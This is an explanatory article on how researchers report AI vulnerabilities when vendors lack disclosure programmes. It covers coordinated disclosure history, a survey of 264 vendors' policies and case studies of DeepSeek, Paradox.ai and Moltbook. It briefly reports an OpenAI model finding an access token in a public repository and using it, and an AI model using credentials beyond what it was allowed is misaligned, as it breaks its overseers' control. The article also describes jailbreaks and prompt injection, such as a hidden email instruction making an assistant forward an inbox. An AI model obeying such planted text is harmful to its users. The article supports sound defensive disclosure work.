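# Reporting AI vulnerabilities through private and informal routes

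## What is a back channel for reporting AI flaws?

A back channel is any route for reporting an AI vulnerability to the vendor outside the vendor's disclosure programme, such as a direct message to the founder or a conversation with a friend on the staff. An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model, or in the product built around it, that lets someone cause harm or get past a limit the vendor set. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the model, or a product that depends substantially on one. People outside the company find many of these weaknesses and have to report them to get them fixed. Many vendors publish rules and an address for such reports, which together make up a disclosure programme.

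People turn to back channels when the vendor has no reporting programme, or has one that excludes the kind of flaw they found. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reviewed the policies of 264 AI vendors and found no public reporting channel for 36% of them. Most vendors that mentioned jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards should block) refused reports of them.

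### How a formal report travels

The formal procedure comes from ordinary software security and is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), or coordinated disclosure for short. The finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* breaks the procedure into stages. The guide is from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken in vulnerability reports since 1988.

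Someone who finds a flaw and writes down how to reproduce it then needs an address to send the report to. Some companies put one in security.txt, a small text file at a standard location on their website. Foudil and Shafranovich defined the format in *RFC 9116*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) specification, because "proper reporting channels are often lacking" and flaws may go unreported as a result. The file has named fields such as "Contact:", so that both software and people can read it.

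Ideally the address belongs to a disclosure programme. Its rules set out which products and flaws the vendor will consider (the scope) and how researchers may test the products. If the vendor pays for valid reports, the programme is a bug bounty. Some programmes include a safe harbour, the vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers or restrict their accounts for good-faith research. Other vendors publish only an email address and a few lines of text. Piao and colleagues counted 21 of these, which are a borderline case because the reporter has somewhere to write but no stated rules to rely on.

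Vendors should acknowledge a report when they receive it, but not all of them promise to do so by a given time. Piao and colleagues found a commitment on response or repair times in 65% of policies that mention AI and 31% of those that don't.

The next step is triage, in which an analyst checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is relative to others in the queue. The analyst rejects some reports because they are too vague to reproduce or the vendor already knows about the problem. If a report passes triage, engineers develop and test a fix, and the reporter can confirm that it works.

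During this time the flaw is usually under embargo, meaning that everyone who knows about it keeps it secret. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join the embargo and as it lasts longer, and it treats evidence of real attacks as a strong reason to publish sooner. An embargo differs from a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which some bounties require researchers to sign before taking part. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) contrast the older custom of an embargo lasting a few months with AI bounties whose NDAs can silence a researcher indefinitely.

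The embargo ends when the vendor, the reporter, or both publish an advisory describing the flaw and the remedy. The advisory often includes a CVE identifier, a public reference number that people use to make sure they are discussing the same software vulnerability. Customers then install the fix, unless the product runs on the vendor's servers, in which case the vendor installs it.

A coordinator, a third party that takes in reports, contacts the affected vendors and arranges publication, can step in at several of these points. This is useful when a vendor does not answer or when one flaw affects many products. CERT/CC is one such coordinator. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it forwards a report as soon as practical and includes the reporter's name unless the reporter objects. It normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC prefers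 that vendors with the authority to issue CVE identifiers for their own products do so. For eligible cases that it coordinates, it assigns the identifier itself if no affected vendor has that authority or if the vendor declines. CERT/CC can also decline to take a case.

### Security holes and model behaviour

That sequence assumes that somebody can repair the flaw. Many AI vulnerabilities can be repaired because they are ordinary security holes in AI products. For example, if a company leaves a database of users' chatbot conversations open to anyone who finds its address, an engineer can fix the problem by restricting access, much as they would for any other database.

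Weaknesses in a model's behaviour are harder to handle than bugs in conventional software. Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, so they can usually trace a bug to specific lines. A model's behaviour comes from statistical rules learned from vast amounts of data, so there may be no faulty line to correct. Jailbreaks are one such weakness, and the most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests.

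Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's email might forward the inbox to a stranger because one message contained a hidden instruction to do so.

Prompt injection can belong to both kinds, since the weakness is in the model but the damage can be an ordinary breach. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, does not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, yet Piao and colleagues note that it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code of their choice. Vendors in their sample accepted flaws most readily when the description named the security property that had failed, such as access to another customer's data. A programme that would reject a trick labelled "jailbreak" may therefore accept the same trick when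 the reporter demonstrates that it steals data.

Vendors and some researchers disagree about how far behavioural flaws can be fixed. OpenAI has argued that model security issues suit bounties poorly because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google has written that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work at the AI safety organisations MATS and FAR.AI, reply that a company can usually implement a fix once it learns of a particular jailbreak, and that some defences block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true, because Google's is about eliminating jailbreaks in general, while a report concerns one jailbreak, which a new filter may well stop. The report is therefore worth making, but the vendor cannot easily say when the problem is over, which the formal sequence relies on to decide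 when to publish.

### The forms a back channel takes

Piao and colleagues use "back channel" narrowly, for the reporting routes of eight vendors, including OpenAI, Dropbox and GitHub, that exclude AI issues from their reward programmes but accept reports of them elsewhere. The route might be a web form, a button inside the product or a mailbox with a name like "safety@", none of which pays a reward. A back channel of this kind, published by the vendor itself, is an alternative channel.

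In the wider sense, the term also covers routes that vendors don't advertise. A researcher using a personal route goes through an individual, for example by messaging an employee, guessing an executive's email address or asking an acquaintance to pass something on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they needed personal contacts on the relevant teams to draw attention to their findings, and point out that most researchers have none.

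Institutions also share information about flaws privately. A testing organisation may report to a vendor under a standing arrangement, or one vendor may warn another that a jailbreak works on both their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has brokered an agreement for its members to exchange such information.

Suppose a doctoral student finds a paragraph that, when pasted before almost any question, makes a company's chatbot answer things it should refuse. The company's bug bounty covers only security holes, not jailbreaks, so she can't file the paragraph there, get a ticket number, wait out the embargo and publish. She can instead use an alternative channel, the company's safety mailbox, and hope that someone reads her message. She can take the personal route and message a former classmate who works on the chatbot's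 safeguards. Or she can give the paragraph to a non-profit that tests models for several companies, whose staff discover that it also works on a competitor's chatbot and warn both firms through their usual contacts. Her choice determines who sees the flaw first, and that person may not be able to get it fixed.

### From private lists to coordinated disclosure

Private reporting is older than the formal procedure. Schneier (2001) recounts in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that in the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor. Administrators also told one another. Burt (1987), in *Unix Security Mailing List reborn*, set out who could join one private list about holes in Unix, an operating system common on research computers. Applicants had to be root users, with full control of their machine, and the machine had to belong to a commercial, governmental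 or educational institution. Otherwise they needed permission from every root user between their system and the nearest acceptable one. Home computers and student-run workstations did not qualify. Burt also complained that a year's worth of mail to the list had consisted entirely of requests to join, with no articles submitted.

Gorsuch ran a Unix mailing list, described in *Security mailing list* (Gorsuch, 1989), to warn administrators of serious dangers before these became common knowledge. The typical member ran a large site or handled security for a large vendor, so a flaw posted there could reach a manufacturer without any formal report. Gorsuch thought the list was an excellent compromise between secrecy and telling the world how to break in. People outside such lists had reason to be less satisfied, but opening the lists to the public also had drawbacks. When someone proposed releasing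 one list's contents to a public newsgroup after 60 days, Moran (1988), in *Security mailing list*, objected that many sites had no access to newsgroups. Moran argued that the delayed release would only create "a larger group of privileged characters", while everyone else would face attackers who now had the details.

That argument took place in the same month as the Internet worm, a self-copying program that reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. Brock (1989), in *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks*, told a congressional subcommittee that many affected users did not know how or to whom to report the problem, and that vendors did not always repair security holes promptly. An informal network of internet users brought the worm under control, according to the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response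 Teams*.

The US government responded by giving that network a centre. In December, DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, with its coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon. DARPA intended it as a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities, and considered a network of key contacts an important part of that work. The centre was a formal channel with a telephone number that anybody could call, but DeHart (1989), writing for it, described its mission as supplementing the existing mechanisms of "informally organized experts".

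CERT at first published nothing until a fix was ready. According to Schneier, vendors therefore had little reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. Frustration with this led to full disclosure, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw so that public pressure forces vendors to fix it. The best-known venue for this was the Bugtraq mailing list. Chasin (1994), in *FROM THE MODERATOR*, reminded the list's roughly 2,000 members that it existed for detailed discussion of Unix holes, including how to exploit them.

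Vendors strongly objected when researchers published details of flaws. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), then head of Microsoft's security response centre, argued that researchers were arming criminals. He cited five recent worms that used published techniques, some with the same file names and code. Schneier answered that attackers sometimes know of a flaw months before the vendor does, and that a return to secrecy would bring back denial and inaction.

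Culp gives good evidence of the harm that a ready-made exploit can do, but he does not answer Schneier's point about motive, because he offers little evidence on whether vendors would have written the patches without the threat of publicity. Schneier favoured telling the vendor that the flaw would be published in a few weeks, then publishing it on schedule. He opposed handing out easy-to-use attack tools and publishing flaws in critical systems when nobody could easily fix them and exploiting them would cause serious harm. A universal jailbreak that yields weapons instructions comes close to this second case. CERT/CC also describes a middle course, limited disclosure, in which the finder tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds the technical details.

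By then CERT/CC had already adopted a deadline for publishing vulnerabilities. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 the centre would publish them after 45 days, whether or not a patch was available, with some exceptions. This gave vendors time to work on a fix but prevented them from delaying publication indefinitely.

The present name came a decade later, when Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the term "responsible disclosure", which had itself become a point of dispute. Under Microsoft's definition, the finder reports privately to the vendor or a coordinator and gives the vendor a chance to offer tested updates before details become public. Earlier publication is possible if attacks are under way. The definition contains no deadline, so people who endorse coordinated disclosure can still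 disagree about whether to publish after 45 days. The nearest provision in CERT/CC's policy for a model weakness that no patch fully removes is the one that extends the schedule for threats requiring "hard changes", such as changes to the core of an operating system.

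## How many AI companies leave researchers without a formal route?

About a third of AI vendors publish no way to report a vulnerability. Many of the others have policies that exclude flaws in a model's behaviour or never mention them. The best figures come from a paper by Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, published at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium. They found no earlier systematic study of how disclosure policies treat AI vulnerabilities. Their data end in August 2025, and some of the largest vendors have since changed their rules.

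### How the researchers found and read the policies

Piao and colleagues identified AI companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm whose customers consult the lists when deciding what to buy. They did not rely on companies' own descriptions because many companies advertise products as AI that use very little of it. They took nine categories, including foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products are built), code assistants, software-testing tools and data science platforms. After merging each company's products, they had 264 vendors. They put companies with products in several categories in the most central one, so a firm that sells both a foundation model and a code assistant counts as a model provider. They excluded AI consultancies and companies that merely put a chatbot on their website.

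The researchers looked for a reporting policy for each vendor in security.txt files, using an index called Firebounty. They also searched HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, three platforms that host bounty programmes for other companies, and ran ordinary web searches. Finally, they checked the vendor's own website. Someone with a flaw to report would look in much the same places, though probably less thoroughly.

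The search found 168 policies. The researchers classed a policy as a bounty if it offered money, as an unpaid programme if it set out scope and rules, and otherwise as a security contact. They divided each policy into up to 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour.

Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers used keywords to extract 422 passages from these vendors' policies and labelled each by content, for example as a justification for excluding a flaw. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages to check consistency. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One researcher labelled the rest. The labels affect the findings about scope and reasons much more than the count of vendors with no channel, which depends mostly on whether an address exists.

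### Vendors with no channel at all

The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme, and 21 vendors (8%) gave only a contact address. That leaves 117 vendors (44%) without a full disclosure programme, counting those that gave only an address.

About a quarter of the vendors with no channel published some security information, such as a "trust centre" page describing the company's internal practices, but these pages give researchers nowhere to send a report. The rest, 27% of the whole sample, published no security information. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI vendors are young companies that put growth ahead of security processes.

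The paper compares the 64% of AI vendors that have some reporting channel with a market research estimate that 72% of Fortune 100 companies run bounties. This makes the AI vendors look better than they should, because the 64% includes unpaid programmes and vendors that only list a contact address. Only 40% of the AI vendors run bounties. But Fortune 100 companies are among the largest in the United States, and the lack of a bounty is less surprising at a start-up than at a bank.

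The share of companies without a formal route varies greatly with what they sell. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting mechanism, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues think these platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser. If so, outsiders will find fewer flaws in them, but anyone who does find one will probably still have no formal way to report it.

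A company can have a policy that is of little use to researchers. Nearly 40% of the companies addressed fewer than six of the 15 elements, and only 6% addressed all of them. A researcher might therefore find an address but not learn which products the vendor wants tested or whether it will pay.

### Programmes that exclude the flaw

A researcher can also find a programme that does not accept reports of AI vulnerabilities. Of the 264 vendors, 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, and 24% described only conventional ones. Another 22% had a policy or contact address but did not clearly name any type of vulnerability. Model providers were again ahead, with 48% mentioning AI vulnerabilities.

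Among policies that mention AI, whether a report is accepted depends heavily on the type of flaw. The table below uses the paper's counts of how often policies put each type in or out of scope. The percentages are recalculated from those counts because the paper gives two different acceptance rates for hallucination (14% and 17%) and for harmful output (42% and 45%).

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
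|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

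Vendors almost always accept the flaws at the top of the table, which are familiar from ordinary software. Acceptance is also high for model extraction, probably because it threatens the vendor's own property. Acceptance is lower for flaws that mainly affect the model's output.

Only 11 of the 264 vendors address jailbreaks. Three expressly accept them and eight refuse them, so one vendor changing its mind would move the acceptance rate among these 11 by nine percentage points. Of the rest, 96 have no channel and 157 have an address or a programme but do not mention jailbreaks.

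Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that involved vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accept such problems as vulnerabilities. The comparison may overstate the mismatch, because the database depends heavily on press reports and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a security hole that a vendor fixes quietly.

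### The reasons vendors give

Eight vendors excluded flaws that had no demonstrable impact, the most common reason given. Asana, which makes work-management software, ruled out bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven vendors regarded the behaviour as expected. Five, including Meta, objected that the results were not reproducible, and four, including GitHub, considered the risk low enough to accept. Only two said they could not patch the flaw, although that reason is prominent in arguments about whether bounties suit AI models.

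Reproducibility is difficult because a model can answer the same question differently each time. But a vendor can set a reproducibility threshold, as OpenAI has since done for prompt injection. The objection is also weak for universal jailbreaks, which are reliable by definition.

Google explained its position on jailbreaks more fully in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who typed it, which makes the harm to users hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a given bug, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Finally, there may be infinitely many jailbreaks.

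The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is convincing when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but much less so when the chatbot gives instructions for a weapon, because the potential victims are outside the session. The difficulty with duplicates is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a vendor could still accept unpaid reports and give each one a ticket number.

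In their recommendations, Piao and colleagues cite the phrase "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", which is also in their paper's title, as an example of the reasoning vendors use to keep harmful content out of scope. The phrase comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, where Google was explaining that such risks differ from security holes because engineers should often leave the feature in place and add protections against exploitation at scale. The programme existed to reward reports of abuse risks, so the phrase on its own does not show that Google refused them.

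### Three profiles of vendor

Piao and colleagues classify 46 of the 264 vendors as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. These labels describe how a vendor's policy treats AI flaws in general, and a vendor in any group may still refuse reports of jailbreaks.

The proactive vendors say something affirmative about reporting AI flaws. Piao and colleagues call nine of them active supporters, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. These nine typically describe the flaws they want reported and publish testing guides or examples. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, add AI products or AI flaws to an existing policy, usually just by listing them. The remaining eight accept AI issues only through an alternative channel. The other 38 proactive vendors, or 14% of the sample, had a formal programme that made some provision for AI flaws.

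Silent vendors have a policy or an address but have not updated it for AI. Of the 115 silent vendors, 49 host their policy on a bounty platform that has added AI categories to its submission form. A researcher can select "prompt injection" from a menu and submit the report without knowing whether the vendor considers it valid. The other 66 have neither the menu nor any guidance.

The "restrictive" group covers 96 vendors with no channel and only seven that expressly refuse AI reports. The label is harsh for the 96, who may never have considered the question. The seven include Tripadvisor and the Brazilian bank Nubank, though Nubank described its exclusion of products built on language models as temporary. The seven and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, five more than the 48 whose policies the researchers say mention AI vulnerabilities. The researchers may have classified a few borderline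 cases differently in the two counts.

Policies change quickly, so any such classification can soon become outdated. The earliest mention of AI that the researchers found in archived policies dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Updates were rare until 2023. At least 20 vendors revised their AI provisions in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025.

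### What the count can miss

The 36% figure counts vendors for which the researchers found no channel, so it may include some that have one. A company might share a security contact only with its customers, or advertise a private bounty only to invited researchers. Piao and colleagues identified ten private programmes but could not see what these covered. GitHub now has both a public and a private bounty, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. But a channel that researchers could not find with three kinds of search is of little use to an outsider.

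A policy that doesn't mention AI is even harder to interpret, since a vendor may fix a kind of flaw that its policy leaves out, as Cursor did. The 115 vendors with such policies therefore include some that would welcome a report of an AI flaw and some that would close it unread, and a researcher cannot tell from the policy how a vendor will respond.

The choice of sample, by contrast, probably makes the study understate the share of vendors across the industry with no provision for AI flaws. Gartner's lists favour established products. When the researchers took a preliminary look at smaller vendors that build on other companies' models, those vendors did not appear to have begun addressing AI flaws in their policies.

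A flaw in a vendor's product may lie in a model that the vendor does not control, so a researcher may not know which company to contact. Piao and colleagues recommend that these vendors either forward reports to the model provider or disclose which models they use and direct researchers to the right policy.

### The largest vendors' rules since August 2025

OpenAI has changed its position the most. The rules for its security bounty, published on Bugcrowd, used to exclude model issues and direct them to a feedback form. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026), which accepts reports of prompt injections where an attacker's text hijacks another person's AI agent. The attack must cause a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and it must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly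 to user harm and has a specific remedy.

Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead. The rules do not mention prompt injection. Anthropic does welcome reports of ways around the permission prompt that Claude Code, its coding agent, shows before running a command, but it warns that many will be duplicates while it works on a broader fix. That month, Anthropic (2026) also closed its older unpaid programme to new reports and sent researchers to the bounty. This did not close a formal route for jailbreaks, because the old programme had also excluded adversarial testing of models.

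Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that it would take over the AI issues previously covered by the abuse programme. According to SecurityWeek, the new programme accepts reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or steal a model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Content problems go through a feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn say this function records details that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version.

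Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistant, and more at its discretion. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* generally doesn't pay for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, a leak of the hidden instructions that steer the assistant, or harmful content. Microsoft's separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot treats prompt injection the same way. People can still report content problems through Microsoft's research portal by selecting "AI derived harm".

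Microsoft's Copilot rules also tell researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, so a jailbreak of one of those models can fall outside both companies' bounties.

All four companies treat prompt injection differently from jailbreaks. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft will pay for reports of a prompt injection that harms another user, under certain conditions, and Anthropic's rules could cover one that bypasses a technical barrier. None of the four routinely accepts ordinary jailbreaks in its public bounty.

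Two of them do pay for universal jailbreaks, in programmes with restricted entry. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays accepted applicants, who must sign an NDA, up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. People outside the programme can submit such jailbreaks through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into a continuing private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Both companies occasionally run other targeted campaigns, but there is usually no paid programme for a universal jailbreak that produces, say, instructions for fraud.

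Judging by their rewards, these companies seem to take the most dangerous jailbreaks seriously but give most other behavioural flaws lower priority. OpenAI's public safety bounty launched with a maximum of $7,500, according to Quinn, when its security bounty paid up to $100,000. By November, the security maximum had reached $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Not all bounties pay less for AI flaws. Of the 33 for which Piao and colleagues found public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

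Companies are also changing their formal routes for reporting ordinary security holes. Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products, including those that contain other companies' code, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. Google, by contrast, has temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its reward programme for open-source software. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes the pause to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which Google considers invalid.

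## How do researchers reach a company that publishes no contact?

When a vendor publishes no contact, someone who finds a flaw has to work out who could fix it, then get that person to read a message from a stranger. Researchers usually start with addresses that might exist for reporting flaws, then try individual employees and the founder. If nobody answers, they can turn to an outside organisation with influence over the vendor, such as a large customer or the company that hosts its product.

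### Where researchers look first

CERT/CC's *Finding Vendor Contacts* lists the methods the centre has used to reach vendors it had never dealt with. The first is a web search for the vendor and phrases such as "report a vulnerability", followed by a check for a security.txt file. A reporter can also check code-sharing sites such as GitHub, where a developer may have left an email address. A reporter who finds no address can post a public message on the project's page asking how to send a report privately. CERT/CC advises keeping details of the flaw out of that post because attackers can read it too.

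The next step is to guess an email address. Many companies use the same few mailbox names, and CERT/CC suggests "security@", "support@", "abuse@", "info@" and "sales@". A report sent to a sales mailbox will reach the right engineer only if a salesperson sees that it is urgent and knows who that engineer is. If no one replies, the sender can't tell whether anyone read the message.

Researchers then search LinkedIn profiles, conference talks and old blog posts for people who work for the company, or used to. Even a large AI company may have to search this way when it has a problem to report. In autumn 2026 OpenAI discovered that one of its models had found an access token for Mailinator, an email-testing service, in a public code repository and used it. Kenst (2026) describes in *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own* how OpenAI copied him in on its warning because he had done some developer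 relations work for Mailinator. He didn't own the token or the repository, and he never learned how OpenAI had found him. He passed the message on, and Mailinator replaced the token.

OpenAI's email named the affected Mailinator domain but left out the token, so it would have done little harm if it had reached the wrong person. Kenst thinks companies still need clear, monitored contact points and shouldn't rely on former employees to forward warnings, but he adds that people can't always find the formal route.

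A founder's social media account is most useful at a small company, where the founder may also run the servers. At a large company, a message is one among thousands. CERT/CC describes social media as occasionally useful for first contact when other methods fail, and also recommends telephoning. It has sometimes sent a fax, or a letter to an executive. In the United States, a reporter can send the letter by certified mail and get a receipt signed by the recipient as proof of delivery.

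A large customer can reach its supplier through the people who manage its contract, and the supplier has a commercial reason to listen. A hosting company knows who pays for the server and may be able to take it offline. CERT/CC expects a reporter to make reasonable attempts at contact, by which it means "considerably less than exhausting the entire list" of methods. After that, the reporter can ask a coordinator to take over or publish the flaw.

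### Tools that look up a contact

A free tool called *lookup.disclose.io* can do much of this searching. It comes from Disclose.io, a project that promotes vulnerability disclosure. A researcher enters whatever the flaw affects, such as a web address, a software package or a mobile app, and the tool returns the likely owner and the ways to report the flaw to them.

The launch note *Lookup.disclose.io is now live* describes a tool that checks security.txt files, bounty platforms, domain registration records and a database of more than 1,500 disclosure programmes. It can also move from one source to the next, for example from a software package to its code repository, then to the website of the organisation behind the repository, and finally to that website's security.txt file. If these searches fail, the tool falls back on the national computer emergency response team, which can act as coordinator.

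The difficult part is working out who owns the affected system. In August 2026 Disclose.io took its tool, lookup.disclose.io, to two security conferences in Las Vegas and asked visitors to break it. *What Vegas Told Us About lookup.disclose.io, and What We Changed* (Disclose.io, 2026) lists the mistakes they found. The tool had attributed one organisation's GitHub page to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. It had mistaken a customer's site hosted by JFrog, a software company, for JFrog's own. For PowerDNS, it had listed a bounty platform that the company had left long before, even though PowerDNS was publishing the correct route in its security.txt file.

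Errors like these can hurt the reporter, because a company that receives a report about a system it doesn't control may mistake the sender for someone scanning networks without permission and reply with hostility. Disclose.io corrected these errors within days, and the tool now marks which of its answers are assumptions. It also ranks contacts the owner has authorised first, then contacts the tool has inferred, then coordinators. Disclose.io still warns on the tool's page that a result is a lead and does not prove who owns a system or whether a programme covers it.

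Disclose.io runs a forum where researchers ask for help finding contacts. Its post *Start here* describes most requests as some version of "I found something at company X" from researchers who can't find anyone to tell. For the third of AI vendors with no channel, the tool has no address to find, so it can probably offer only an inferred contact or a coordinator. The researcher must then either hand the case over or keep looking for a person.

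### DeepSeek: a fix without a reply

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just become famous for its AI models. Within minutes, Wiz found a database that anyone on the internet could open and control without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys.

Wiz's researchers didn't know whom to tell, so they eventually sent their findings to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find, according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*. Futurism reports that they guessed some of the addresses and that nobody at DeepSeek replied. DeepSeek still closed the database, within 30 minutes of the mass email according to Engadget and within an hour according to Futurism. HotHardware's *DeepSeek AI Stumbles As Sensitive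 User Data Is Exposed To The Web* quotes Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak telling Reuters that it took "less than an hour". Wiz published no log of its messages, so the half-hour figure is approximate.

The timing strongly suggests that someone at DeepSeek read one of the messages, because it would be quite a coincidence for the company to find the hole itself within an hour of Wiz's email. That is still possible, since its staff had reason to be looking at their systems. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, reports that DeepSeek had announced a large-scale attack earlier that week.

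A report can succeed even when the sender hears nothing back. Wiz could check from outside that the database was closed, but it could not learn from DeepSeek whether anyone else had copied the data. Luttwak thought others had probably found the database too.

Writing to everyone is also risky, since each recipient learns of the hole while it is still open. Wiz could reasonably accept that risk because the database was so easy to find. The risk would be harder to justify for a flaw that attackers were unlikely to discover on their own. In that case, a first message that only asks for the right contact, or one like the message OpenAI sent to Mailinator, reveals much less.

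### Paradox.ai: telling the customer as well

McDonald's franchisees in the United States screen job applicants with a chatbot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the hiring website. They got into a test account with an easily guessed password. The system didn't check which records that account was entitled to see, so they could also open other applicants' records.

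Carroll and Curry (2025) write in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* that they could not find a public contact for reporting the problem and "had to resort to emailing random people". They say Paradox.ai's security page just told visitors not to worry about security. They informed both Paradox.ai and McDonald's at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June.

McDonald's replied after 38 minutes and asked for technical details. An hour and 45 minutes after the first report, the test account's password no longer worked. Carroll and Curry heard nothing more, so they asked for an update the following evening. Paradox.ai confirmed 34 minutes later that it had fixed both problems.

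The password and the second flaw needed separate fixes. Disabling the test account shut out the researchers, but Carroll and Curry say that anyone with an account on the hiring site could have exploited the second flaw. Paradox.ai says it also fixed the second flaw within a few hours. The researchers' log doesn't list when that fix was made, only when it was confirmed, more than a day after the report.

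McDonald's later said it had ordered Paradox.ai to fix the problem immediately, according to Communications of the ACM. The researchers had written to both companies at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the order sped up the repair, if at all. But McDonald's answered first, and as a customer it could make demands of Paradox.ai that the two researchers could not. It also had its own reason to want the information, since the records belonged to people applying for jobs at its restaurants.

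Carroll and Curry write that the flaws gave access to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai (2025) replies in *Responsible Security Update* that the records were chat interactions and that most contained no personal information about a candidate. It says the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which included a candidate's details, and that nobody else had used the test account. The 64 million figure matches the serial number of the researchers' own test application, so it may be a better count of records than of people.

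In the same statement, Paradox.ai took responsibility, thanked the researchers, and promised to put a security address on its website and start a bug bounty, which would give the next person to find a flaw a formal way to report it. The company also said the incident had affected only one customer. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, questioned whether the lapse was as isolated as the company claimed, citing recent security breaches involving Paradox.ai employees in Vietnam.

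### Moltbook: several fixes in one night

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. It spread rapidly in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had left all of the coding to AI. The site kept its data with Supabase, a database host, but nobody had set the rules that limit what each visitor may see. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could therefore read and change the entire database. It held login keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages.

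Wiz sent a direct message on X to Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and described the flaw 18 minutes later. The first fix, at 23:29, protected the tables with the login keys and the owners' details but left others open, and a second fix at 00:13 closed several of those. Wiz kept testing and found that it could still alter any post on the site, which Moltbook blocked 13 minutes later. Wiz then found more exposed tables, one with about 29,000 email addresses, and the maintainer secured them within ten minutes.

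If Wiz had sent one email and stopped after the first fix, strangers could still have rewritten posts and planted prompt injections for the AI agents that read them. An inexperienced maintainer may repair only what the report describes and miss the same mistake elsewhere. A live conversation lets the researcher check each repair and report the next problem at once. One fix was awkward for Wiz, which had changed a post's title to prove that it could and then couldn't change it back. The Moltbook team deleted the text a few hours later.

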